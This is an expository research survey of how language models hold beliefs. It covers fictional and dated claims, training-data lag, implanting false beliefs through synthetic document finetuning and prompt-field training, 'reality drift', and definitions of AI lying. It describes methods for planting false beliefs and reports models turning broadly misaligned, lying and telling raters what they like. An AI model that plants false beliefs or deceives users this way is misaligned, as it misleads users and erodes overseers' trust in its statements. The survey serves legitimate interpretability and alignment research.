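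A document that contradicts a model's beliefs is evidence, so a change in the model's representation of truth isn't by itself a sign of role-play. The chakra conversation is different because it contained claims and flattery but no good reason to accept the claims. A probe would have to distinguish these cases before anyone could say that a conversation had changed what a model believes.

### One set of beliefs or many

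These results have two main interpretations. A network might have one set of beliefs, with the persona determining only its output. Playing the flat-earther would then be like acting, and a good probe would give the same reading in every role. Alternatively, beliefs might depend on the persona, so that the network represents a claim as true in one role and false in another, and there is no further fact about what it believes.

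For settled facts and short role-play, the evidence favours a single set of beliefs shared by the model, the assistant and the characters. Llama represents what Darwin would accept separately from what is true, and it usually gives up Darwin's errors when someone questions them. The repaired probe finds the assistant's answer even while the model is playing someone else. The long conversations are the best evidence for the persona-relative view, but they reversed the probe readings only on the subject under discussion. The stories had little effect, so it also seems to matter that the model appears to have made the claims itself. Researchers could check the reversal directly by running the repaired probe on the chakra conversation, as both studies used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. If the repaired probe's readings stayed the same, the reversal would probably be a fault in the earlier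 probe.

None of this shows that a common set of beliefs extends to disputed claims, because almost all the test questions have answers that the default assistant knows. On free will, a network may represent what a determinist and a libertarian would each say without marking either view as true. In that case, only the characters would have anything like a belief about it.

The results also don't show whether a common set of beliefs belongs to the network or to the default assistant, because the two agree on almost every question in these studies. Researchers could test this by training an assistant to insist in every conversation that there are nine planets. If the activations still represented "eight" as true, and the network used that information in other tasks, the belief that there are eight planets would belong to the network and not to the assistant.

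The result might depend on the training method. A character's claims stay fairly distinct from what the network represents as true under prompting and persona finetuning, but less so under character training and emergent misalignment. Character training is the more important case for ordinary chatbots, because developers use related methods to shape the assistant. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a constitution that describes its character. The assistant's beliefs may therefore be harder to separate from the network's than Darwin's are.

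The context of the training examples matters as well as their content. Marks and colleagues describe how finetuning a model on insecure code can make it broadly malicious, but the effect disappears if the user's prompt in each example asks for insecure code. The model writes the same code in both cases, but when the user has asked for it, the code is no longer a sign of a malicious speaker, so training is less likely to change the assistant's character.

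## Claims that hold only in a story or only at an earlier date

A corpus contains many sentences like "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" and many like "Sherlock Holmes never existed". These two seem contradictory only because the first leaves out "in Conan Doyle's stories". Likewise, "in 1990, astronomers counted nine planets" is compatible with the count of eight they have used since 2006. Writers usually omit such qualifiers because readers can supply them.

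A model that can work out the missing qualifiers predicts its corpus better. Take the sixty passages that give the number of planets as eight and the forty that give it as nine. Suppose thirty of the forty were written before the 2006 vote, in a style that makes this clear, and all the other passages are more recent. A model that ignores the dates can't get its average loss below 0.67. A model that recognises them can give "nine" a probability of 1 in the thirty old passages and "eight" a probability of 6/7 in the rest, which lowers the loss to 0.29. Some loss remains because ten of the recent passages still say nine, which their dates can't explain.

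### Truth in a story

The best-known account of the story qualifier is David Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978). Lewis treats a sentence about Holmes as containing an operator, "in such-and-such fiction", which the speaker may leave unspoken. He defines the operator using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. "In the fiction, P" is true if, among the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, P holds in those that differ least from our own. For the Holmes stories, these are worlds where Watson is a real doctor reporting real cases.

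A claim that Conan Doyle never made can still be true in the stories. Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo because the real Baker Street is nearer to Paddington, and nothing in the stories requires it to be elsewhere.

Lewis also gave a second version, which compares worlds with what the author's community believed instead of with the facts. Suppose everyone in 1950 believed the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and a novelist that year described a Moon landing without mentioning the wall. An astronaut in the novel couldn't see the wall under the first version, because nobody could in reality, but could see it under the second. To continue such a novel convincingly, a model may need to represent what people believed in 1950 as well as what is true.

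Adding "in the story" to a claim doesn't remove contradictions within the story. Conan Doyle put Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one book and in the leg in another. In a postscript to *Truth in Fiction*, Lewis warned against applying his account directly to an inconsistent fiction, because everything would then be true in it, and suggested first separating out consistent parts. *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, by Badura and Berto, instead adds impossible worlds, where contradictions can hold. It treats truth in fiction as what readers would believe after a make-believe revision of their beliefs.

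### Truth at a date

Gottlob Frege held that a present-tense sentence expresses a complete thought only together with the time at which someone utters it. On this view, people who wrote "there are nine planets" in 1990 and "there are eight planets" in 2010 expressed different thoughts, and both could be right. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, define the correct answer to a question in a similar way. Each question *q* has a set of answers, each with a start and an end date, and the correct answers at time *t* are

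A(q, t) = all answers *a* with start(a) ≤ t ≤ end(a).

For the number of planets, the set would contain "nine" from 1930, when Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto, to 2006, and "eight" from 2006 onwards.

The drop from nine planets to eight in 2006 is unusual because only the meaning of "planet" changed, whereas a footballer's move to a new club changes a fact about the world. The question "How many planets were there in 1990?" therefore has two defensible answers, nine by the usage of the time and eight by today's. Asking how many planets astronomers counted in 1990 is a better test of what a model has learned about the change, because the only correct answer is nine.

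### Contradictions that remain

The Great Wall was never visible from the Moon. Adding "according to a popular myth" would make the claim true, but adding "according to the people who believe it" would do the same for any falsehood. People who repeat the myth are also asserting it, whereas Conan Doyle never asserted that Holmes existed.

Attaching dates to claims doesn't resolve every contradiction. It can't reconcile the two Wikipedia articles that give 1492 and 1515 for the same French duchy, because the dates themselves conflict, and it doesn't settle the disagreement over free will. People who want Pluto reinstated as a planet know when the vote took place and think astronomers made the wrong choice. A model can't coherently accept both sides of these disagreements, so it has to take a side, be unsure or have no view.

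### Bikini Bottom and Norminsk

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests how 21 open models respond when made-up claims surround real ones. Its statements about cities include true ones (Surat is in India), false ones, fictional ones (Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob's home, is in the Pacific Ocean) and ones with newly invented names (Norminsk is in Jamoates). It also uses similar sets of statements about medical treatments and word definitions.

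In the main test, models were given 100 made-up statements followed by a true one and asked whether the last statement was true, false or neither. The table gives the median share of true statements that models accepted without the made-up statements but not with them.

| Statements placed in front | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling like that of real names | 51% | 49% |
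| Invented, with spelling like that of fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional, whether or not true in the story | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional and true in the story | 17% | 29% |

Familiar fictions disrupted the models' answers less than unfamiliar inventions did. We would expect this if models have learned that Bikini Bottom is fictional and so don't treat statements about it as evidence about Surat. But a hundred unrecognisable names might also make the whole prompt look like nonsense, and a model might then answer "neither" without any change in what it believes about India. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of familiarity from the effects of other differences that come with it.

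They also retrained truth probes with the made-up statements labelled as true. The new probes rejected under 2% of the true city statements that the original probes had accepted, and under 8% of the definitions. These figures are weak evidence of stable beliefs, because the true statements kept their labels and retraining a probe doesn't change the model. The rejected statements were often ambiguous. One was that Lima is in the United States, which is true if it means Lima, Ohio.

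In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine models directly whether information was factual, counterfactual or fictional. They started with facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, then replaced names, places or dates with other real ones for the counterfactual versions and with invented ones for the fictional versions. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, classified 54.2% correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. The three smallest models scored between 33% and 36%. A small version of Gemma 4 gave the same answer in all five attempts on 90% of the items, but was right on only 37.5% because it called almost everything factual.

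Ignorance explains part of this, because someone who doesn't know when the Battle of White Mountain took place can't tell a true date from a false one. The fictional names were also new, so the study shows little about how models treat famous characters like Holmes.

The models usually wrote up false information as faithfully as true information. Texts based on counterfactual data scored only 0.05 points lower for faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5. Occasionally a model used its own knowledge instead of the data. When the data gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year.

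### Stored with the claim or inferred from context

A model could store a claim with its qualifier attached, or store the bare claim and work out the qualifier from the context. For fiction, a name can provide much of that context. Nearly everything written about Holmes comes from the stories or discusses them, so a model that has learned that Holmes is fictional can apply this to a new sentence about him. The name "Solar System" doesn't help a model date a claim, because it appears in texts from every period.

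Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how a date in the prompt affects the fact a model recalls. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but if the year is 2020, it is Juventus. The researchers ran four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on pairs of prompts that differed only in the year, and copied the activations at the end of the subject's name from one run into the other. With the activations from the 2010 prompt, a model running on the 2020 prompt would favour Real Madrid more and Juventus less, with little change for Ronaldo's other clubs. A general "2010" adjustment, calculated from other subjects, had at most about a quarter of this effect, so the year had mostly changed how the model represented that particular subject.

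The year also affected the answer in a second way. The models used the year directly at the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers turned it into a preference for one answer. The two effects were roughly additive. The first was larger for questions about which office someone held, and the second for questions about which sports team someone played for.

These models therefore store several answers with some link to their dates, and the year in the prompt determines which one they give. But Niwa and colleagues kept only facts that a model could already answer correctly for at least two different years, so the results don't show how many of a model's claims have a date attached. A model may also learn a claim without the qualifier that came with it in the training text. For example, finetuning on documents that flag a claim as false can lead a model to treat it as true.

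### Why old text outweighs new text

If a question contains no date, and no historical persona implies one, the model has to answer for some year or other. The amount of text from each period affects which year it is, and this puts recent changes at a disadvantage. Suppose that writing on a subject grows by 20% a year, that nobody revises old pages, and that a fact changed *n* years before developers collected the corpus. The share of the text written since the change is

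1 − 1/1.2ⁿ

or 17% after one year and 52% after four. After twenty years it is 97%, so the age of the corpus alone wouldn't explain why a current model said that there are nine planets.

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, point out that people also update old documents, which should favour recent facts, but this helps less than it might because the old versions often remain in the corpus. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed this with monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured which month's versions a model predicted best and called that month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

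RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Much of this older text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases contain a lot of old text. Software for removing duplicates had also missed many near-copies. Models trained on the Pile did match their stated Wikipedia date of March 2020, because the Pile's creators had included that copy three times. When developers removed the repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier.

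A developer's stated cutoff can therefore mislead users, and the model's own answer may mislead them more. OpenAI gave a cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, but *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models on time-sensitive facts, found that the model's reliable knowledge ended in September 2023. When asked, the model gave September 2021, and it often answered questions about later events instead of declining.

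### Knowing the new answer and giving the old one

Dhingra and colleagues were among the first to study how undated text affects a model's answers. They trained models on news articles from 2010 to 2018, in which LeBron James's team could be the Cavaliers or the Lakers depending on the date. They worried that a model would average over the years and have little confidence in either team, so they put the year in front of each training text, as in "year: 2014". On a scale from 0 to 100, this raised scores on changing facts from 28.1 to 29.6 for the years in the training data, and from 19.8 to 22.2 for the two years after it. The gains were small, but the method let one model give different answers for different years.

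Zhao and colleagues studied models trained without such labels. They collected 20,148 questions whose answers had changed at least four times between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers matched the facts of 2019 best. The researchers then finetuned it on questions paired with the answers for 2022, without mentioning a date. On new questions, its score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9, while its score against the best-matching answer from any year barely changed (55.9 before and 55.4 after). The finetuning therefore seems to have taught the model few new facts and mostly led it to use later facts it had already learned. Finetuning on answers for 2010 nearly tripled the score for that year.

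Models newer than Llama 2 also lack a consistent sense of the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two ways, by asking models what year it is and by looking at the verb tense they use for different years. A model continues "In 1960 there" with "was", but for a year far enough ahead it prefers "is" or "will". The first year at which this happens is the present that the model's verbs imply. In 13 base models, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

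The two measures disagreed when the researchers told a small model, finetuned to use such information, that the current year was 2005. It then said the year was 2005, but its verb tenses still implied 2020. Across 351 target years, the stated year matched the prompt 94.6% of the time and the verbs matched 1.7% of the time. In the best of the larger models, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the stated year always matched and the verbs matched 53% of the time. These models may only be acting as if the prompt were true. Verb tense could also be a grammatical habit that has little to do with belief. Either way, it may be wrong to assume that a model believes it is any one year.

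A classifier can detect traces of training order in a model's activations, but these traces are no substitute for dates. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model again on an early set of facts, those facts moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. The traces lasted through 30 further rounds of training on all the sets mixed together, although the classifier's accuracy fell from over 90% to about 63%, still above chance. With extra finetuning, a model could also report which of two training stages a name came from, with 80% accuracy. It isn't known whether models use this information without such finetuning.

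### Three models that say "nine"

Suppose three assistants tell a user in 2026 that the Solar System has nine planets. The first has learned about the 2006 vote that reduced the count to eight, but takes the year to be 2005. The second knows that it is 2026 but never learned about the vote. The third knows the year and both counts but answers for an earlier date, as Llama 2 often did. To tell them apart, the user could ask when the accepted number of planets last changed and how many years ago that was.

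| Question | Takes the year to be 2005 | Never learned of the vote | Answers for the wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many planets are there? | Nine | Nine | Nine |
| When did the accepted number last change, and how many years ago was that? | 1930, 75 years ago | 1930, 96 years ago | 2006, 20 years ago |
| How many planets do astronomers count in 2010? | Eight | Nine | Eight |

The second question does not mention the vote, because that would give the answer away. Adding the two numbers in the reply gives the year the assistant assumes it is, such as 1930 + 75 = 2005. If the assistant that never learned of the vote also assumed it was 2005, the two assistants would give the same reply, but their answers to the question about 2010 would differ. A real model's sense of the date may vary, so it could say that the number changed in 2006 and still do its arithmetic from 2005.

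Each assistant needs a different fix. Putting today's date in the prompt should correct the first. The second needs newer text, from further training or a web search. The third already has the right answer, so a date in the question or finetuning like that of Zhao and colleagues may be enough.

An assistant that sided with Pluto's defenders would also say "nine" and would give the same answers as the third assistant to the other two questions. If the user then asked whether nine is still right, the third assistant should correct itself, while the one that sided with Pluto's defenders would argue that the astronomers were wrong.

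## Beliefs implanted by training on false documents

An assistant that says there are nine planets may have learned this from old textbooks or from people who want Pluto reinstated, but nobody can check without knowing exactly what text it was trained on. Researchers can get around this by adding the contradiction themselves. They pick a claim that a model gets right, train the model further on documents that contradict it, and test which claim its answers support. They know what the model answered before and which documents they added, and they can compare the further-trained model with an unmodified copy. This is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on contradictory text, but it is an unusual case because the new documents all agree with one another and come after the rest of the model's training.

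The method is called synthetic document finetuning, and the most thorough study of it is *Believe It or Not*, by Stewart Slocum and colleagues. One claim they implanted was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

### The recipe

The researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model proposed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then wrote and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model, to predict the text, as in pre-training. Each synthetic document began with a short tag, which the model received as input but was not trained to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the finetuned model tended to mention the claim in mostly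 unrelated conversations.

They repeated this for 24 false claims of four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the claim conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
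| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

Models usually began to adopt a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and egregious claims needed the most. The researchers also measured the strength of the model's existing belief before training, using the probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well different claims took hold. The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility predicted this much less well.

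### How deep the belief goes

A model that answers "450°F" may have learned only that one reply. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, which has three parts.

The first is generality, or how far the claim spreads to related reasoning. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe heat safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged which temperature each answer fit better, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous answers.

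The second part is robustness. The researchers told the model that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the model to find the errors in a passage that stated the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. The third part is whether truth probes classify the implanted claim the same way they classify ordinary knowledge.

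The researchers compared document finetuning with two methods that need less computation. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the best one. For direct editing, a program called AlphaEdit changed the model's weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F.

Prompted models used the false claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged, which suggests they still held their original belief. Direct editing with AlphaEdit did poorly on almost everything, and making more edits didn't help. AlphaEdit changes one link between a subject and an object at a time, so the researchers had to break each story into single sentences. Short sentences lost their connection to the rest of the story, and in longer ones AlphaEdit tied the change to the surrounding words instead of the subject.

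Document finetuning implanted beliefs most effectively. Most of the implanted claims affected related tasks and held up when challenged, and the models often defended them with details from the invented world. Extra reasoning made little difference. A finetuned Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. Models switched between the false claim and the true one partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases, though this may only mean that nobody has trained them to question their beliefs.

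Egregious claims were the main exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. The model seems to have two beliefs about the law rather than one, each active in a different context.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of a single description did about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on questions about consequences, which test the depth of the belief. People mostly repeat the Great Wall myth as one bare sentence, so a model might likewise learn to repeat it without connecting it to anything else.

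A model may recall a claim easily but not act on it. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a team at the evaluation group Apollo Research reports that finetuned models often gave the implanted fact when asked but ignored it in tasks where it mattered. The team got models to act on the claims more by leaving out the tag and sometimes the web pages, and by writing documents closer to the intended task. How widely a model uses a claim therefore depends partly on how easily the task prompts the model to recall it, and a model that fails to use a claim may still believe it.

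### What probes can still detect

In the standard probe test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary facts and applied it to the implanted claims. A method passed only if the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Document finetuning passed for most claims except the egregious ones. Passing is weak evidence of belief, however, because prompting also passed, even though prompted models often gave up their claims when challenged.

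The researchers then asked whether any direction in the activations could separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, and also used 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. Because half of the implanted facts were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting recent training or machine-written text.

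These adversarial probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it, probably because the model had learned little or nothing that conflicted with the plausible claims. Its original training text contained no reports from 2025 about Indonesia and BRICS, whereas a claim about methane in concrete conflicts with the chemistry the model had learned.

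However, a probe can distinguish a claim even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. One adversarial probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text is. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected their tone. Slocum and colleagues also found a related side effect, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes. When they trained a model without the tag or web pages, the change in its activations revealed the subject of the implanted claim even when the model was reading unrelated text.

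The experiment controls what the model reads, but it doesn't provide an independent measure of what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model holds an implanted belief requires much the same methods as finding out what any model believes, and that role-play can mislead researchers in both cases.

### Labelling the documents as false

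Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims. When the researchers asked models directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were false. The models could understand the warning but apparently didn't apply it while learning.

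An instruction to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with a notice that certain claims were false but the assistant must act as though they were true. When they later removed the notice, the model didn't believe the claims. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Finetuning on insecure code likewise changes a model's character less if the user has asked for insecure code. But when the same instruction appeared at the top of a document instead of a conversation, it completely prevented belief only in the egregious claims.

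Later work, including *Negation Neglect*, also suggests that simply labelling a document false is a poor way to stop a model from believing it. In informal experiments prompted by that paper, a LessWrong user, gabeorosan, found that putting such a label before the document had little effect. Belief fell significantly more when the label attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert reject the claim. The user thinks these labels work better because they resemble the way ordinary text marks falsehoods. If so, "Conan Doyle wrote the following" should protect a model better than "the following is untrue", but nobody has yet tested this thoroughly.

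### Believing whatever the prompt contains

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a special field of its prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, and before each document they put the fact it was about in that field. They tested the model on facts it had never seen.

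The belief rate is the share of answers in which the model acts on the fact without citing the prompt as its source, in either the answer or its written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1. In a larger model with 27 billion parameters, about 90% of answers followed the fact, but at most 20% did so without citing the prompt, so this model had mostly learned to follow the field in the prompt.

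The finetuned models could invent facts to defend a claim. In a prompt, the researchers stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995 and asked a small OLMo model why Apple's own history gives Cupertino and 1976. The model attributed the confusion to a 2006 rebranding that it had made up.

But under pushback, the belief was weaker than one implanted by ordinary document finetuning. In one test, a user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted it. The original Qwen model still asserted the false fact in 0.6% of these conversations, and the finetuned one in 47%.

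Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens to count how many of the ten words an activation most strongly promoted were words like "false" and "wrong". Just after a false fact in the special field, the original model averaged 0.53 such words and the finetuned model 0.01, about the same as for a true fact. This suggests that the finetuned model wasn't internally treating the fact as false. But training had also cut the count for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, from 1.74 to about a third of a word. The count also did not predict which facts the model would defend under pushback, so a low count is not a sign of firm belief.

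To stop the model from citing the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning that rewarded it for using the fact without naming the source. This raised the belief rate, in some tests to the level of ordinary document finetuning, and 55% of facts now survived the two rebuttals. They warn that the higher belief rate is hard to trust because they trained the model on the same measure they used to test it. The model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before. The rebuttal test is somewhat better evidence, since the reward didn't cover it, but it still measures only what the model writes.

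### Losing track of what is real

Training a model to believe one falsehood can make it more credulous about others. To measure this, researchers ask whether something is real or fictional and calculate

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

from the probabilities the model gives to the two words. Separation is the average *p* for real things minus the average for fictional ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that the model can't tell them apart. Sutradhar and Roger matched 24 real things with 24 newly invented ones, such as the Irrawaddy River with the "Ondari River". They did the same for famous fictions, including Sherlock Holmes.

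| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation, invented | Separation, famous fictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| Finetuned on documents about one fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 | 0.925 |
| Finetuned with facts in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 | 0.985 |

The second row averages 25 models. Their loss of separation came entirely from giving too much credence to invented things, most of which were unrelated to the training documents. Famous fictions were less affected, presumably because the models had already learned that these were fictional.

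Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this "reality drift" in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* and report worse cases. They trained models on documents describing an AI system with hidden habits, such as promoting itself. Qwen3-14B's separation between real and made-up things fell from 0.87 to 0.31, and the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

They suspected that the documents were interfering with post-training, and tried a method they call grafting. They trained the base model on the documents, worked out how its weights had changed, and added that change to the assistant:

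grafted weights = assistant weights + (base weights after the documents − base weights before)

Grafting approximates what would have happened if developers had included the documents before post-training. Separation on Qwen was now 0.70, and the grafted model believed in the things the documents described at least as strongly as the model trained in the usual way (98% against 95%). A more informative measure is the gap between belief in those things and belief in unrelated made-up ones. This gap was 75 percentage points with grafting but only 36 without, because the model trained in the usual way also gave unrelated made-up things a 59% chance of being real. Much of what looks like an implanted belief may therefore be a general tendency to treat made-up things as real.

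Truth probes on Qwen's activations suggest that ordinary document finetuning mainly made the model less sure of things that exist, although its answers indicated that it had begun to believe in things that don't. The average probe reading fell from 76% to 60% for real things and rose only from 45% to 50% for made-up things.

The tag that Slocum and colleagues used reduces this drift. When Nutter and colleagues added it, the probability that the ordinarily trained model assigned to made-up things fell from 59% to 28%, but the model also showed the intended habits less. Researchers at Apollo instead removed the tag so that models would act on what they had learned.

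### Trained to assert, or trained to believe

After training, two models can give the same false answer even though only one of them believes it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that this difference can affect how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. They finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers of increasing absurdity. In their trivia set, for example, the answers range from the Eiffel Tower being in Madrid to it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on mildly wrong mathematics and to over 60% after training on the most absurd mathematics, although nothing in the training data was harmful.

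Absurd answers differ from mild ones in many ways besides how strongly a model disbelieves them. The researchers therefore took 12 facts that the model already believed and, for each, taught it the same false alternative in two ways. One false alternative was that Remain won Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In the "instructed-false" version, the model wrote the training answers under an instruction to answer incorrectly and never admit it. In the "immersive-false" version, it wrote them after reading a coherent account of a world in which Remain had won. The researchers then removed the instructions and the account, so both training sets contained only ordinary questions and confident false answers. In *Believe It or Not*, by contrast, the instruction to pretend stayed in the training examples and kept the model from believing the claims.

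They used a truth probe to measure how much of the old belief survived:

surviving belief = (average reading for true statements − average reading for false ones) / spread of readings on unrelated text

A positive value means the model still represents the truth as more true than the falsehood it now asserts. Most models trained on the immersive version scored below zero, so they had apparently come to believe the false claim. They were also less misaligned than the models trained on the instructed version for 11 of the 12 facts. Among the models trained on the instructed version, those with more surviving belief were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions. That figure excludes a fact about Pluto, which produced more misalignment than the surviving belief predicted.

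Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the conflict between what a model asserts and what it believes seems to cause the misalignment. The evidence fits this, but another possible explanation is that a model told to answer incorrectly writes in a subtly different way, and further training on those answers teaches it to imitate a dishonest speaker. A simple classifier could tell the two sets apart by their wording, but a method for detecting traits such as dishonesty in a model's activations rated them about equally. The study used only questions and answers, so the result may not carry over to document finetuning.

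If the researchers are right, even correcting a model can train it to assert something it takes to be false. Suppose that developers want a model trained only on text from before 2006 to say that there are eight planets. Rewarding the answer "eight" would have this effect, because the model learned that there are nine. Documents that explain the 2006 vote and the new definition of a planet, which excludes Pluto, would give the model a reason to believe the answer.

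## Lies, errors and other false statements

If a model believes there are nine planets but says "eight" because its developers reward that answer, its statement is true but may still be a lie. Whether a speaker is lying depends on what the speaker believes, even if that belief is wrong.

### The standard definition

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which is to make a statement to another person that you believe to be false, intending them to believe it is true.

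Because a lie is a statement, someone who keeps quiet about an important fact may deceive people but doesn't lie, unless the silence is an agreed signal. The speaker must also believe that the statement is false, so an honest error is never a lie, however much harm it does. A true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is with his cousins, but by coincidence the man is in the cemetery.

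The traditional definition also requires the speaker to believe they are addressing a person. Taken literally, this means an AI agent that gives false information to another program isn't lying, and neither is a model that thinks it is talking to an automated test. Some philosophers reject this requirement, and researchers who test language models generally leave it out.

The intention to deceive is the most disputed part of the traditional definition of lying. Requiring it explains why actors and novelists aren't liars, but may also exclude some lies. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated in an exam and tells the dean that he didn't. The student doesn't intend the dean to believe him, and denies cheating only because the dean never punishes students who don't confess. Carson counts this as a lie. Some defenders of the traditional definition reply that the student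 does intend to deceive the dean.

A definition of lying that doesn't require an intention to deceive must exclude acting some other way. Don Fallis proposed in 2009 that you lie if you say something you believe to be false while believing that a norm against doing so is in effect. The norm applies in the dean's office but not on a stage, so actors don't lie when they deliver their lines. Mark Antony's line that Brutus is an honourable man is a counterexample. The norm applies to his speech, but he isn't lying, because he wants the crowd to understand the opposite of what he says. Fallis later required the liar to intend to communicate the false claim itself. *Lying and Deception* notes that even if some lies involve no intention to deceive, the traditional definition might still capture the kind that philosophers care about most.

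Fallis's first version is the easiest to apply to language models, because much of the evidence is in the conversation. A user suspends the norm against saying what one believes to be false by asking for a boastful tour guide's lines, but not by asking plainly whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The traditional definition requires evidence that the model intends to mislead the user, which is at least as hard to get as evidence of what it believes.

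### Guessing, indifference and misleading truths

A hallucination is a fluent invention, such as a reference to a scientific paper that doesn't exist. If the model believes the paper is real, this is an honest error. But if it names a different paper each time it is asked, it probably has no belief about which paper is real, and by the traditional definition it can't be lying. Carson and Seana Shiffrin set a stricter standard, by which people lie if they state something without qualification that they don't believe is true, even if they don't believe it is false. Applied mechanically, this standard would classify a program that only counts words as a liar. It makes more sense for a model that can tell when it is guessing and hides this from the user.

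Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* describes speakers who don't care whether what they say is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Frankfurt's example of a speaker who doesn't care is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers only to make the audience think well of him. An assistant that has learned to say whatever raters like would fit this description. A base model fits it less well, because it may not be trying to impress anyone or do anything else. Researchers could test for indifference to the truth by varying the evidence and the user's wishes separately. An indifferent model's answers would change with the wishes but not with the evidence.

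True statements can deceive too. If a user asks how many planets there are, an assistant could reply that generations of schoolchildren learned there were nine. This is true, but it leaves the user with the wrong number. Philosophers call this paltering, and most don't count it as lying, so a test that detects only lies will miss it.

### Which belief counts

Definitions of lying for AI systems differ mainly in which belief the statement must contradict. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies, because otherwise a detector would have no sign of lying to find. They contrast this with earlier work that counts a statement as a lie if the model holds the contradictory belief in any context. Von Klinski and colleagues use the default belief, meaning what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no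 incentive to lie.

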